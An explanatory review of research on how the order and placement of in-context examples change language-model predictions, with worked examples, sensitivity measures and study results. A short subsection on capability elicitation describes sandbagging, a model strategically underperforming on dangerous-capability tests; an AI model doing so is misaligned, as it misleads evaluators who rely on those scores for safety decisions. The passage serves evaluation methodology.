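# How the order of in-context examples changes what a language model infers

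## In-context examples and what it means to reorder them

A language model is a neural network that predicts what text comes next. In-context learning is its ability to do a task from examples in its prompt, the text a user supplies, without changing its weights, which are the numbers set by training. To sort film reviews into positive and negative, for example, a user can paste in a few sorted reviews, add a new one, and take the model's next word as the answer. This often works well, but the answer can change when the same examples appear in a different order, even if the order is irrelevant to the task. Researchers have been measuring this effect since about 2021.

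Much of the vocabulary comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), whose paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They gave the model tasks purely as text and sorted prompts by the number of worked examples, which are called demonstrations or shots. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no examples, a one-shot prompt has one example, and a few-shot prompt typically had 10 to 100, the number that fitted in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Later models accept far longer prompts, and a many-shot prompt holds dozens to thousands of examples. The query is the new input that the model must answer.

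### Four reviews, two orders

Here is a 4-shot prompt for the review task, with invented reviews:

```
Review: A warm, funny film. Sentiment: positive
Review: I wanted my money back. Sentiment: negative
Review: The cast is superb. Sentiment: positive
Review: Two hours of nothing. Sentiment: negative
Review: Slow at first, but the ending is worth it. Sentiment:
```

The last line is the query. The sketch omits the task definition that opens many prompts, such as the product-review layout in *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (Lou, Zhang and Yin, 2023). The model processes the tokens from left to right and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. At the end of the prompt, the evaluator compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" and takes the more probable word as the model's answer.

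Now the same four demonstrations in another order, with the query still last:

```
Review: Two hours of nothing. Sentiment: negative
Review: I wanted my money back. Sentiment: negative
Review: The cast is superb. Sentiment: positive
Review: A warm, funny film. Sentiment: positive
Review: Slow at first, but the ending is worth it. Sentiment:
```

Each such order is a permutation of the set. Four demonstrations have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 permutations, and k demonstrations have k!. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested models on all 24 orders of a set like this one, with two positive and two negative sentences from a standard sentiment dataset. The 24 orders fall into six label patterns (the first prompt above alternates, the second has both negatives first). Each pattern has four permutations, which differ only in which review fills each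 position. Ten demonstrations have 3,628,800 orders, too many to test in full, so researchers test a sample.

In symbols, with demonstrations $d_1,\dots,d_k$, query $x$, permutation $\pi$ and possible labels $v$, the answer is

$$\hat y_\pi = \arg\max_v P(v \mid d_{\pi(1)},\dots,d_{\pi(k)},x).$$

In this expression, $\hat y_\pi$ can vary with $\pi$. Suppose the first order gives "positive" a probability of 0.62 and "negative" 0.31, with the rest spread over other tokens. A second order might give 0.55 and 0.38, so the answer is still "positive" but its probability is lower. A third might give 0.44 and 0.49, which changes the answer to "negative". Over a test set of several hundred queries, some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and accuracy changes only by the difference between the two. A study that reports only accuracy will therefore miss changes in probability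 that leave the answer the same, as well as changes in answers that cancel out.

Order can matter partly because the model processes the prompt from left to right. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes a case with ten demonstrations. The model computes its internal representation of the first without access to the other nine, and that of the tenth with access to all nine before it. The query has access to all ten in any order, but their representations depend on their positions. The two prompts above therefore contain the same information for a human reader but lead to different computations in the model.

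How much example order affects a published score depends on whether the prompt changes between test questions. Brown and colleagues drew a new random set of examples for each question, so the effects of lucky and unlucky orders tend to average out. Many evaluations instead use one fixed prompt for every question, which makes the whole score depend on a single order.

### What else can move in a prompt

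The literature uses "order" and "position" for at least three things, and a result about one of them is not evidence about the others.

Demonstration order is the one in the example: the worked examples change places among themselves, and nothing else moves.

Option order is the order of the answer choices in a multiple-choice question, so a prompt can have one even if it contains no demonstrations. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) repeats each question, shifting every option along by one letter each time until each option has appeared under every letter. It counts a flip whenever the content of the chosen option changes. A model that always answers "A" therefore flips, because A stands for a different option on each repeat.

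The two kinds can get tangled. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct option under the same letter for every question of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and repeated the test for each of the four letters. For the small model Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy under the best and worst letter differed by 15.3 percentage points with no demonstrations in the prompt and by 56.9 points with five. Nobody had reordered the five. The paper suggests that demonstrations can add a bias of their own, for instance when their correct answers fall unevenly over the letters. (For GPT-5.2 the gaps were 3.6 and 2.2 points, so this is mostly a small-model problem, though DeepSeek-V3.2 also went from 1.6 to 10.1.)

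The whole block of demonstrations can also be moved. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, kept five demonstrations in the same order and placed the block at the start or end of the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message), or at the start or end of the user's message. Only the last of these positions puts the demonstrations after the query. On MMLU, averaged over ten models, accuracy was about 69 or 70% in each of the three positions before the query and 45% after it, compared with 34% without demonstrations. The three earlier positions did not differ significantly. This fits the left-to-right account, because when the query comes first, the model has to process it without the demonstrations, and only the final prediction can draw on both.

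Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, tested demonstration order and placement separately on the same ten recent models, using a five-level sentiment task with 25 demonstrations. They also tested a change related to option order, reversing the scale that runs from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer on 18% of the test sentences across demonstration orders and on 61.5% across placements. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 10% and 13.5%. Comparisons between tests within a model call for caution, because a sentence counts as changed if any condition changes the answer, and some conditions are more drastic than others. But the models clearly rank differently across the tests. Grok 4.3 had one of the lowest rates for the reversed scale (9.5%) and one of the higher rates for demonstration order (29%).

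From here on, "order" without a qualifier means demonstration order.

### Orders that mean nothing and orders that mean something

In the review task, whether a slow film with a good ending gets a positive review does not depend on which of four unrelated reviews comes first. Such an order is task-preserving, meaning that it carries no information about the task, so changing it should not change the right prediction. Exchangeability, a related notion in statistics, is stricter. *Scaling In-Context Demonstrations with Structured Attention* (2023) lists invariance to permutation among the design goals for an ideal in-context learner, partly because it would save the work of searching for a good order.

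In other prompts, the order of the examples carries information. If the demonstrations are monthly sales figures of 110, 120 and 130 and the query asks for the next month, 140 is a sensible answer. If the figures are undated, shuffling them removes the trend. Order also matters when one example introduces a notation and the next one uses it. If reordering such a prompt changes the model's prediction, the model is behaving correctly, and it would be a mistake to score the change as instability.

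Worked solutions to separate maths problems are a less obvious case. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) argues that if a model learns from such solutions as it goes along, order should matter because it changes the sequence of intermediate states that the prompt produces. That may be right, but the order is still task-preserving in the sense used here, as long as no solution relies on an earlier one, because the correct answer to the query is the same in every order. A model may well find that answer more easily after one sequence than after another.

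Not all of the remaining sensitivity is clearly an error. The evaluator knows that the examples are in random order but usually doesn't say so in the prompt, and most text that people write is not in random order. If the labels run positive, negative, positive, negative, someone who took this for a pattern would guess "positive" next without reading the review. A model that leans the same way is making an inference that would be reasonable for other text but is wrong for this prompt. This is still a problem for an evaluation, because the score then depends on something unrelated to the ability being tested.

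### Measuring order sensitivity

The usual measure is the standard deviation of accuracy across permutations. Take one set of demonstrations, run the full test set under several orders, and ask how far the resulting scores typically lie from their average. Suppose five orders give these (invented) accuracies:

| Order | Accuracy | Distance from the mean | Squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.74 | −0.06 | 0.0036 |
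| 2 | 0.78 | −0.02 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.0000 |
| 4 | 0.82 | +0.02 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 0.86 | +0.06 | 0.0036 |

The mean is 0.80. The squared distances add up to 0.0080; dividing by five gives 0.0016, and the square root of that is 0.04. So the order sensitivity is 0.04, or four percentage points. (Some software divides by four instead of five, to correct for having only a sample of the possible orders, and gets 0.045. With few permutations it is worth checking which version a paper uses.)

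One set of demonstrations may be unusually touchy, so it is better to repeat this for several sets and average. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, do so with ten sets and ten random permutations. Write $s_i$ for the standard deviation of the ten accuracies that set $i$ produces. Their order sensitivity is then the plain average

$$\bar s = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_{10}}{10},$$

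which came to 0.0197 over the models and datasets they tried, about two percentage points. If the demonstrations themselves changed between the runs behind one $s_i$, the figure would mix the effect of order with the effect of choosing different examples.

The gap between the best and worst orders, which is 12 points in the table, differs from the standard deviation. Trying more permutations can widen the gap but never narrow it, so for the same model, a paper that tested 128 orders will tend to report a larger gap than one that tested five. The standard deviation does not tend to grow with the number of orders tested.

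The main weakness of the standard deviation is that it is computed from total scores, so it can miss changes in individual answers. Two orders that each score 80 out of 100 have a standard deviation of zero, yet they can disagree on as many as 40 questions if they get no question wrong in common. Several of the studies above therefore also count changed answers. Ok and colleagues and Wang and colleagues report a flip rate, and Cobbina and Zhou report what they call prediction change. The change in accuracy cannot exceed the share of answers that changed, but many answers can change without affecting accuracy.

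Some answers also change without any reordering, because models often generate words partly at random. When Wang and colleagues ran the same prompt twice with this randomness switched on, between 0 and 16% of the answers differed, depending on the model. Researchers testing the effect of order have to switch the randomness off or measure it separately with repeat runs.

### Elicitation and sandbagging

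Capability elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which lists fine-tuning, prompt optimisation and access to tools as methods. Ordering the demonstrations is a small part of the same effort. An evaluator who tries only one order may record a lower score than another would have produced, and wrongly conclude that the model lacks an ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is only a claim about a testing configuration.

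A model sandbags when it strategically underperforms on a test of an ability it has. Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide when to apply stricter safety measures, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that a model that sandbags on them may be more able to do harm than its scores suggest. An unlucky order of in-context examples can also give a capable model a low score, even if it isn't sandbagging, so an evaluator who suspects sandbagging has to consider order too.

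## How much accuracy moves when a few examples are reordered

In 2021, Lu and colleagues showed that the order of four examples could decide whether a model did a task well or no better than guessing. They tested four sizes of GPT-2, from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 at 2.7 and 175 billion. They used eleven text classification tasks, most with four examples in the prompt, and 256 test items per task. For each task, they tried up to 24 orders of each of five sets of examples. The largest GPT-3 was expensive to run, so they used only two sets and 12 orders for it.

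On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, some orders of the same four reviews gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%, which is what a coin toss would give. Most of the failing orders made the model choose one label far too often. (A model that answers "positive" to everything gets half of a balanced two-label test right.)

Good orders also did not carry over between models. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion one. Lu and colleagues then ranked all 24 orders by score for each model and correlated the rankings, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. The correlation between the two GPT-3 models was 0.05. This low correlation is weaker evidence than the drop from 88.7% to 51.6%, because the largest model's SST-2 scores had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, or about one and a half test items. Its ranking of the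 orders was therefore probably mostly noise, which would correlate weakly with any other ranking. Rankings of the six label patterns also differed between models.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the model and the task. The standard deviations in this table are in percentage points, and the last column is the average of the eleven standard deviations that the paper gives for each model.

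| Model | SST-2 accuracy (SD) | Subj accuracy (SD) | Average SD, 11 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 0.1B | 58.9 (7.8) | 52.1 (0.7) | 5.9 |
| GPT-2 0.3B | 61.0 (13.2) | 54.4 (7.9) | 7.6 |
| GPT-2 0.8B | 74.5 (10.3) | 56.4 (9.1) | 9.0 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 66.8 (10.8) | 59.7 (10.4) | 7.0 |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 78.0 (10.7) | 49.1 (2.9) | 6.3 |
| GPT-3 175B | 93.9 (0.6) | 71.2 (7.3) | 2.4 |

These figures cover different example sets as well as different orders, so they probably overstate the effect of order alone.

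The largest model's accuracy clearly varies less with order, but some of that may come from its high scores. Its standard deviation was 1.7 points or less on every task where it averaged over 80%, and 2.5 points or more on the others. Accuracy has little room to vary when a model gets 94% right under most orders. It also can't fall much if the model is already guessing, which is probably why the smallest GPT-2 looks so steady on Subj, a test of whether a sentence is subjective or objective. Order therefore seems to matter most when a model can do the task, but not reliably.

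Longer prompts did not solve the problem for GPT-2. Accuracy rose with more demonstrations, but the variation between orders stayed high and sometimes grew.

### Order compared with the choice of examples

In *Order Matters*, Li and colleagues ran all 100 combinations of their ten example sets and ten permutations on the same 500 test questions to separate the effect of order from the effect of example choice. The classification prompts contained two examples per label, for a total of 8 to 28, and the maths prompts contained eight.

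A permutation can only be compared across different sets of examples if each set has a starting order. Li and colleagues sorted the classification examples by label and then alphabetically, and the maths examples only alphabetically. A permutation is then a fixed rule for reordering the sorted list. In classification, the same rule gives the same sequence of labels for every set.

Selection sensitivity measures how much accuracy changes when the set of examples varies and the permutation stays fixed. Over 15 models and seven datasets, it averaged 0.0225, compared with 0.0197 for order sensitivity, so choosing different examples moved accuracy only about 14% more than reordering the same ones. The table gives both in percentage points, with the ratio of selection to order sensitivity.

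| Model | Order | Selection | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.23 | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.34 | 1.46 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.29 | 1.66 | 1.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.19 | 1.55 | 1.30 |
| Gemma 2B | 2.17 | 2.79 | 1.29 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.61 | 1.70 | 1.06 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 2.04 | 2.09 | 1.02 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 1.15 | 1.45 | 1.27 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.57 | 2.62 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3 1B | 1.84 | 2.00 | 1.09 |
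| Llama 3 3B | 1.52 | 1.72 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.77 | 3.93 | 1.42 |
| DeepSeek Distill 1.5B | 3.62 | 3.64 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek Distill 7B | 2.87 | 2.81 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5-nano | 2.34 | 1.98 | 0.85 |

The ratio was 0.97 for sorting New York Times articles by topic and 1.14 for sorting them by location. It was 1.01 for AG News (news stories in four categories), 1.15 for DBPedia (encyclopaedia entries in 14 categories) and 1.20 for MMLU. The choice of examples mattered clearly more on the two maths datasets, with ratios of 1.33 for MATH and 1.58 for GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

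GPT-5-nano has the lowest ratio, but Llama 3 8B and both DeepSeek models vary more across orders, so the paper's description of GPT-5-nano as apparently the most order-sensitive model is true only of the ratio. GPT-5-nano's variation comes mostly from two datasets, DBPedia (6.1 points) and AG News (3.8 points), and is about one point on MMLU and GSM8K.

A ratio near 1 is also harder to interpret than it looks. Write the accuracy of set $i$ under permutation $j$ as

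$$a_{ij} = \mu + s_i + p_j + e_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $s_i$ is the general advantage of that set, $p_j$ is the general advantage of that permutation, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever is peculiar to the pair, including chance. Then, roughly,

$$\text{order}^2 \approx \sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2, \qquad \text{selection}^2 \approx \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2.$$

The last term is in both. If it is large, the ratio comes out near 1 whatever the other two are. The overall averages would fit, for example, $\sigma_p = 0$, $\sigma_s = 1.1$ points and $\sigma_e = 2.0$ points. In that case no permutation would be better in general, good sets would be only modestly better, and most of the variation would come from particular examples landing in particular places, or from luck. (This treats averages over many models and datasets as though they came from one experiment, so it is only a rough guide.)

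The GPT-5-nano result is more informative because its ratio is below 1, which means $\sigma_p$ is larger than $\sigma_s$. The model may do better with some label sequences than others, whichever examples fill them, but with only ten sets and ten permutations, the difference could be due to chance.

### From tens of points to two

Much of the difference between the swings reported in 2021 and the two points reported in 2025 comes from comparing best-to-worst gaps with a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 24 orders lie about 3.9 standard deviations apart on average, and the best and worst of ten about 3.1. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, with a standard deviation of 10.8 points on SST-2, should show a gap of around 42 points across 24 orders. A standard deviation of 1.97 points over ten orders should give a gap of about six points.

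A single bad order can widen the gap between the best and worst scores without changing the standard deviation much. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) tested all 24 orders of four demonstrations on Llama-2-7B, measuring the probability the model gave to answers of the right category rather than task accuracy. The scores ranged from 90.7% to 99.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

The comparison also tends to be between the worst cases from 2021 and an average from 2025. In the table above, the largest GPT-3 had an average standard deviation of 2.4 points, which is close to the newer figure even with variation from the choice of examples included. The differences of tens of points came mainly from smaller models.

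Newer models of the same size are sometimes less sensitive to order, but not always. On AG News, Lu and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 7.3 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 4.8 for the small GPT-3. Li and colleagues tested models of one to three billion parameters on the same dataset, and the figures for order alone were 0.9 points for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 1.2 for Llama 3 3B, but 4.7 for Gemma-2 2B, 5.3 for Gemma 2B and 5.9 for the small DeepSeek model. The later study also used more demonstrations per prompt, which may explain some of the improvement in the less sensitive models.

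Order sensitivity also depends on the task. Averaged over models, it was 2.7 points on AG News and DBPedia, 1.7 on MMLU and 1.4 on GSM8K. This is probably because the examples in the news task help to define the labels, such as whether a story about a chip maker's profits counts as business or technology, whereas the right answer to a maths problem doesn't depend on the examples, which mostly show the model what a solution should look like.

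The number of labels is a less convincing explanation, because AG News has four labels and DBPedia has 14, yet their order sensitivities are almost the same. With two labels, a model that predicts only one of them falls to 50%, which helps explain the many scores near that level in 2021, and with 14 labels it would fall much further. But the number of demonstrations rose with the number of labels, so this design can't be used to separate their effects.

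### Flipped answers or better orders

A standard deviation of two points across orders could mean that some orders are better than others, or only that the model gets slightly different borderline questions right with each order. The highest-scoring order would help on new questions only in the first case.

The usual formula for the sampling error of a test score does not settle this. It describes what happens when the questions change, and here every order faced the same 500. A hard question is hard under all of them, so differences in difficulty cancel out. What remains is flipping. Suppose that under a random order the model gets question $n$ right with probability $q_n$, and that questions flip independently of one another. The standard deviation of accuracy across orders is then

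$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{500^2}\sum_{n=1}^{500} q_n(1-q_n)} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{500}} \approx 0.022.$$

Independent flips can therefore produce at most 2.2 points, and only if the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. To produce the observed average of 1.97 points, a model would have to answer about 39% of the questions correctly under only one of two random orders. That seems too many for most of these models.

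But a few very large values inflate the average. Of the order sensitivities the paper gives for all 105 pairs of model and dataset, half are 1.4 points or less, and a value of one point requires disagreement on only 10% of the questions. Flipping could plausibly account for many of these. However, 24 pairs are above the 2.2-point limit, and 18 of those are above three points, up to 8.8 for Llama 3 8B on DBPedia. For pairs above the limit, an order must be moving many answers in the same direction.

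Li and colleagues tested this more directly in a second experiment in the same paper. They tried 128 orders on a separate set of 1,000 development questions, picked the highest-scoring one, and ran it on the 500 test questions. If orders only flipped answers at random, the chosen order should do no better than average on them.

Choosing an order beforehand worked much better on New York Times topics than on GSM8K. On New York Times topics, the median gain over twelve models was 4.1 points, compared with 5.2 for the order that scored highest on the test questions themselves, so most of the advantage was real. On GSM8K, over eleven models, the order that scored highest on the test questions was 3.5 points above average, but the order chosen beforehand gained only 0.9. A large part of the apparent advantage on GSM8K was therefore luck with those 500 test questions, although the method also loses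 some of any real advantage because 1,000 questions will not always identify the best order. The section on capability elicitation discusses how an evaluator should search for a good order.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reordered twelve demonstrations and found that the average margin, a measure of how strongly the model favours an answer, did not change. But the margin on half of the individual prompts moved by more than one nat, a unit of log-probability. An increase of one nat in the log-odds raises a 50% probability to 73%.

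### Adding examples one at a time

Averages can also hide how accuracy changes as a prompt grows. In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, Schoch and Ji (2025) drew 20 examples at random, put them in a random order, and measured accuracy as they added the examples one at a time, from none to all 20. They did this for 20 random orders of each of five sets, using eight models of 0.16 to 13 billion parameters and eight datasets, on at most 256 test items.

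Averaged over orders, accuracy improved mostly with the first eight examples and then levelled off, which agrees with the usual advice to use four or eight. But the accuracy of individual orders kept jumping up and down all the way to 20 examples, and the best score could come at any number of examples.

How much of that variation is due to order depends on the number of examples. After one step, the 20 orders differ only in which example came first, so all the variation comes from the choice of example. For nearly every model and dataset, that single example could help a lot or leave the model worse off than with none. After 20 steps, every prompt holds the same 20 examples, so any remaining variation is due to order or chance. In between, the variation can reflect both the choice of examples and their order.

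Schoch and Ji also tried to find examples that work well in any order. Using Llama2-13B on QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question, they scored each example by the average accuracy of the prompts it had appeared in, then built one set from the six best and another from the six worst. Accuracy varied much less with order for both sets than for random examples. But random examples gave higher accuracy than either set whenever the prompt held more than one example. With the worst six, accuracy stayed at the level the model reached with no examples, which suggests that the model was largely ignoring them. Low order sensitivity alone therefore doesn't show that a prompt is good.

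The models in this study were small and already old in 2025. Newer work suggests that the effect of length depends on the task, and *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* reports that order matters more as reasoning prompts include more worked solutions. The section on long prompts covers that result.

### Moving the whole block

The previous section gave the average result for moving a block of five demonstrations from before an MMLU question to after it, a drop of more than 20 points. The results for single models look very different from the average. In the experiments of Cobbina and Zhou, which used models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters compressed to four bits per weight, these were the accuracies with the block at the start and at the end of the user's message:

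| Model | Before the question | After the question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5B | 50% | 38% |
| Qwen 7B | 69% | 41% |
| Qwen 72B | 81% | 82% |
| Llama 3 3B | 57% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58% | 57% |
| Llama 3 70B | 81% | 77% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 29% |
| Mistral 8×7B | 56% | 12% |
| Cohere 8B | 93% | 5% |
| Cohere 32B | 96% | 86% |

Guessing among four options gives about 25%, so a score of 5% or 12% means the model mostly failed to give a usable answer to the question. It may have responded to the last demonstration instead, since that is where the prompt ended. The Cohere rows are also odd, because an 8-billion-parameter model would not normally beat Qwen 72B by 12 points on this exam. Without Cohere 8B, the average drop is about 17 points instead of 24.

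The two largest models' scores barely changed on MMLU, but they were not as stable on every task. On GSM8K, Llama 3 70B scored 12 with the demonstrations before the question and 42 with them after it, on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures word overlap with the reference answer. Smaller models scored lower with the demonstrations after the question. Llama 3 3B, for example, fell from 37 to 12.

Cobbina and Zhou also report how many answers changed. On GSM8K more than 90% changed for nearly every model, but for free-form answers they counted a change whenever the overlap score moved by more than 0.05, and rewording alone can move it that much. On MNLI, a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, moving the block of examples to the start of the system prompt changed over 20% of Llama 3 3B's answers and under 10% of Llama 3 70B's. This difference may not reflect a benefit of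 size, because every model scored about a third on MNLI, which is the rate for guessing. The largest models should do far better than that, so something other than ability was probably limiting the scores.

### Larger and newer models

Within a model family, reordering the examples usually changes accuracy less in larger models. Li and colleagues found that the variation in accuracy fell from 2.2 points for Qwen2.5 at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.2 at 7 billion, and from 2.0 to 1.2 between smaller and larger Gemma-2 models.

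Llama 3 is the exception, with an order sensitivity of 1.8 points at 1 billion parameters, 1.5 at 3 billion and 2.8 at 8 billion. The rise comes from two datasets, DBPedia and New York Times locations, while the average on the other five falls steadily from 2.0 to 1.6 to 1.3. On DBPedia, the 8-billion model averaged only 33% accuracy over the 128 orders of the search experiment, while the 3-billion model averaged 78%. The larger model is presumably no worse at telling whether a text describes a village or an album, so the order was probably affecting how it answered. Similarly, Gemma-3 27B, the largest open model in the study, had an order sensitivity below one point on five of the seven datasets but 5.3 on MMLU, where no other model exceeded two.

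These cases may help explain the largest recent swing in accuracy. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the same 1,000 MMLU questions with the same five examples in five different orders. The scores were 35.8%, 48.0%, 51.0%, 68.9% and 69.8%. The lowest came from the source's original order, which an evaluator would probably have used by default. The standard deviation was 13 points, compared with 0.7 for Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU in *Order Matters*.

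The scoring method may explain part of the drop, since reordering five questions is unlikely to have removed half of what the model knows. In another experiment in Verma's book, a model recorded as Qwen3-14B scored between 75% and 77% under three ways of prompting and scoring, but 21% under a fourth that looked for the answer letter in the wrong place. If some orders make a model begin its answer differently, a rigid scorer could turn that small change in behaviour into a large loss of accuracy. This is a guess, because Verma reports only accuracy for the five orders, and he also warns against generalising from one model and five orders. Still, large swings remain possible with a model released in 2025 and an ordinary evaluation setup.

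*MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), an entry in a German competition on detecting defamatory offences, found mixed results on open models when it varied the order of the class labels in the demonstrations and the proportion of each class. Neither made much difference on average for Qwen3.5 9B, but the effect of order depended on the class proportions more than in any other model tested, and averaging over the proportions hid this effect. The interaction was negligible in two Gemma-4 models.

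Most of the evidence on the leading commercial models is about how often their answers change, not how much their accuracy changes. The main example is the sentiment test by Wang and colleagues in the previous section, in which even Gemini 3.1 Pro changed a tenth of its answers.

*Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) compares 18 models when other parts of the prompt are reordered, such as answer options or retrieved documents. Stronger models changed their answers much less, with a rank correlation of about −0.95 between ability and flip rate. The paper acknowledges that part of this correlation comes from estimating ability on the same trials. A model that is nearly always right has few chances to switch between right and wrong.

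When reordering examples changes a model's answers, much of the change can be random variation between runs. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) replaced the labelled examples in its prompts, rather than reordering them, and compared the effect with rerunning the same prompts. New examples changed 6.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, several times as many as a rerun did. They changed 11.4% of GPT-5.5's answers and 14.4% of GPT-5.4's, only 1.2 to 1.3 times as many as a rerun did. Without the reruns, the GPT models would have seemed about twice as sensitive to the examples as Claude, even though most of their changed answers were due to random variation.

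The best-controlled measurements of how accuracy varies with example order cover only models of up to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5-nano, the smallest model of its generation. For leading commercial models, the counts of answers that changed when demonstrations were reordered come from one sentiment task, and newer releases have since surpassed the models tested.

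## Recency bias, label bias and calibration

Most of the failing orders that Lu and colleagues found in 2021 made the model choose one label far too often. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) traced this kind of failure to three biases in GPT-3 and proposed a simple correction that later papers still use as a baseline.

On SST-2 film reviews, reordering the same four examples could move the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 54.3% to 93.4%. The test covered all 24 orders of each of ten example sets. Order mattered even with two examples: the model scored 88.5% with a negative review first and a positive one second, but 51.3% with the two swapped.

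Majority label bias makes a model favor the most frequent answer among the demonstrations. It helps explain why one example can be worse than none. On DBPedia, the same model's accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because it often repeated that example's label. Common token bias makes a model favor answers that are common words in its training data. GPT-3 chose the DBPedia category "book" eleven times as often as "artist", although the dataset is balanced. Reordering the demonstrations changes neither the label words nor their counts, so these two biases cannot explain order sensitivity by themselves.

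Recency bias, a tendency to repeat the answers nearest the end of the prompt, can explain why the order of examples matters. When two positive reviews came before two negative ones, GPT-3 heavily favoured "negative". Zhao and colleagues report that the bias could even outweigh the majority label. After three positive reviews followed by one negative, nearly 90% of the answers were "negative". The bias also appeared in a fact-completion task with four demonstrations. GPT-3 repeated the first two answers about 8 percentage points more often than it should have, the third 14 points more often and the fourth 16.

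### From the last label to a changed answer

The biases typically add up to a simple shift in the model's output. A rough way to write this uses log-odds, the logarithm of one label's probability divided by the other's:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{positive})}{P(\text{negative})} = s(x) + b(\pi).$$

Here $s(x)$ is the contribution of the query and $b(\pi)$ is a push that depends on the order of the demonstrations and is the same for every query. Suppose that the push is +0.9 when the last two labels are both "positive" and −0.9 when they are both "negative". The probabilities of "positive" for three invented queries are then:

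| Query | $s(x)$ | Last two positive | Last two negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clearly positive review | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Mildly positive review | 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Clearly negative review | −2.0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Only the mild review changes its answer. With a push of −2.5, the model would label all three reviews "negative", and accuracy on a balanced test would fall towards 50%. Unlike random flipping, this kind of shift moves many answers in the same direction.

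A model that favors one label may still rank reviews well by how positive they are. With one SST-2 prompt, GPT-3 answered "positive" too readily, but Zhao and colleagues could get 94% accuracy from the same probabilities by raising the threshold for a positive answer from 0.5 to 0.68.

### Newer models and the last label

Some small open models still depend heavily on the last example. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters by giving them eight demonstrations with the same label, then queries whose right answer was the other label. No model got more than 12% right. Giving one of the eight demonstrations the other label raised accuracy from 0 to 100% when that demonstration came last, but had no effect when it came first.

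That prompt is an extreme case, and ordinary prompts on larger models show much smaller effects. In *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning*, Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-3.3-70B on four classification datasets. They used the same examples in each arrangement, with an equal number per class. They measured F1, which combines the share of a class's members that the model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. The average F1 differed between the best and worst arrangements by 0.027 for the small Llama, 0.015 for Mixtral and 0.010 for the large Llama.

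Recency was more visible for a rare class, "optimism", which made up only 9% of a set of tweets. Moving the block of optimism examples from the start of the prompt to the end raised the F1 for that class from 0.597 to 0.633 in the small Llama, from 0.496 to 0.505 in Mixtral and from 0.616 to 0.637 in the large Llama. For the small Llama and Mixtral, including enough optimistic tweets helped more than placing them last. With examples in random order, a balanced set beat an ordinary random sample by 0.05 for the small Llama and 0.06 for Mixtral.

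In other prompts the bias runs against the most recent label. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested five open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with 20 pairs of label words. When the labels alternated between "true" and "false" and the last one was "false", Llama 3 answered "true" 79 to 91% of the time in prompts of ten or more examples. When the last one was "true", it answered "true" only 28 to 44% of the time. The prompts ending in "true" contained one more "true" than "false", so majority label bias and recency bias should both have favored "true".

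The model may have been continuing the alternation. Guo and Yuan leave the cause open, but they found no such effect when the examples were grouped by label. Liu's results also fit this explanation. In Pythia models with at least a billion parameters, strict alternation between "cat" and "dog" produced accuracy gaps of 72 to 81 points compared with shuffled labels.

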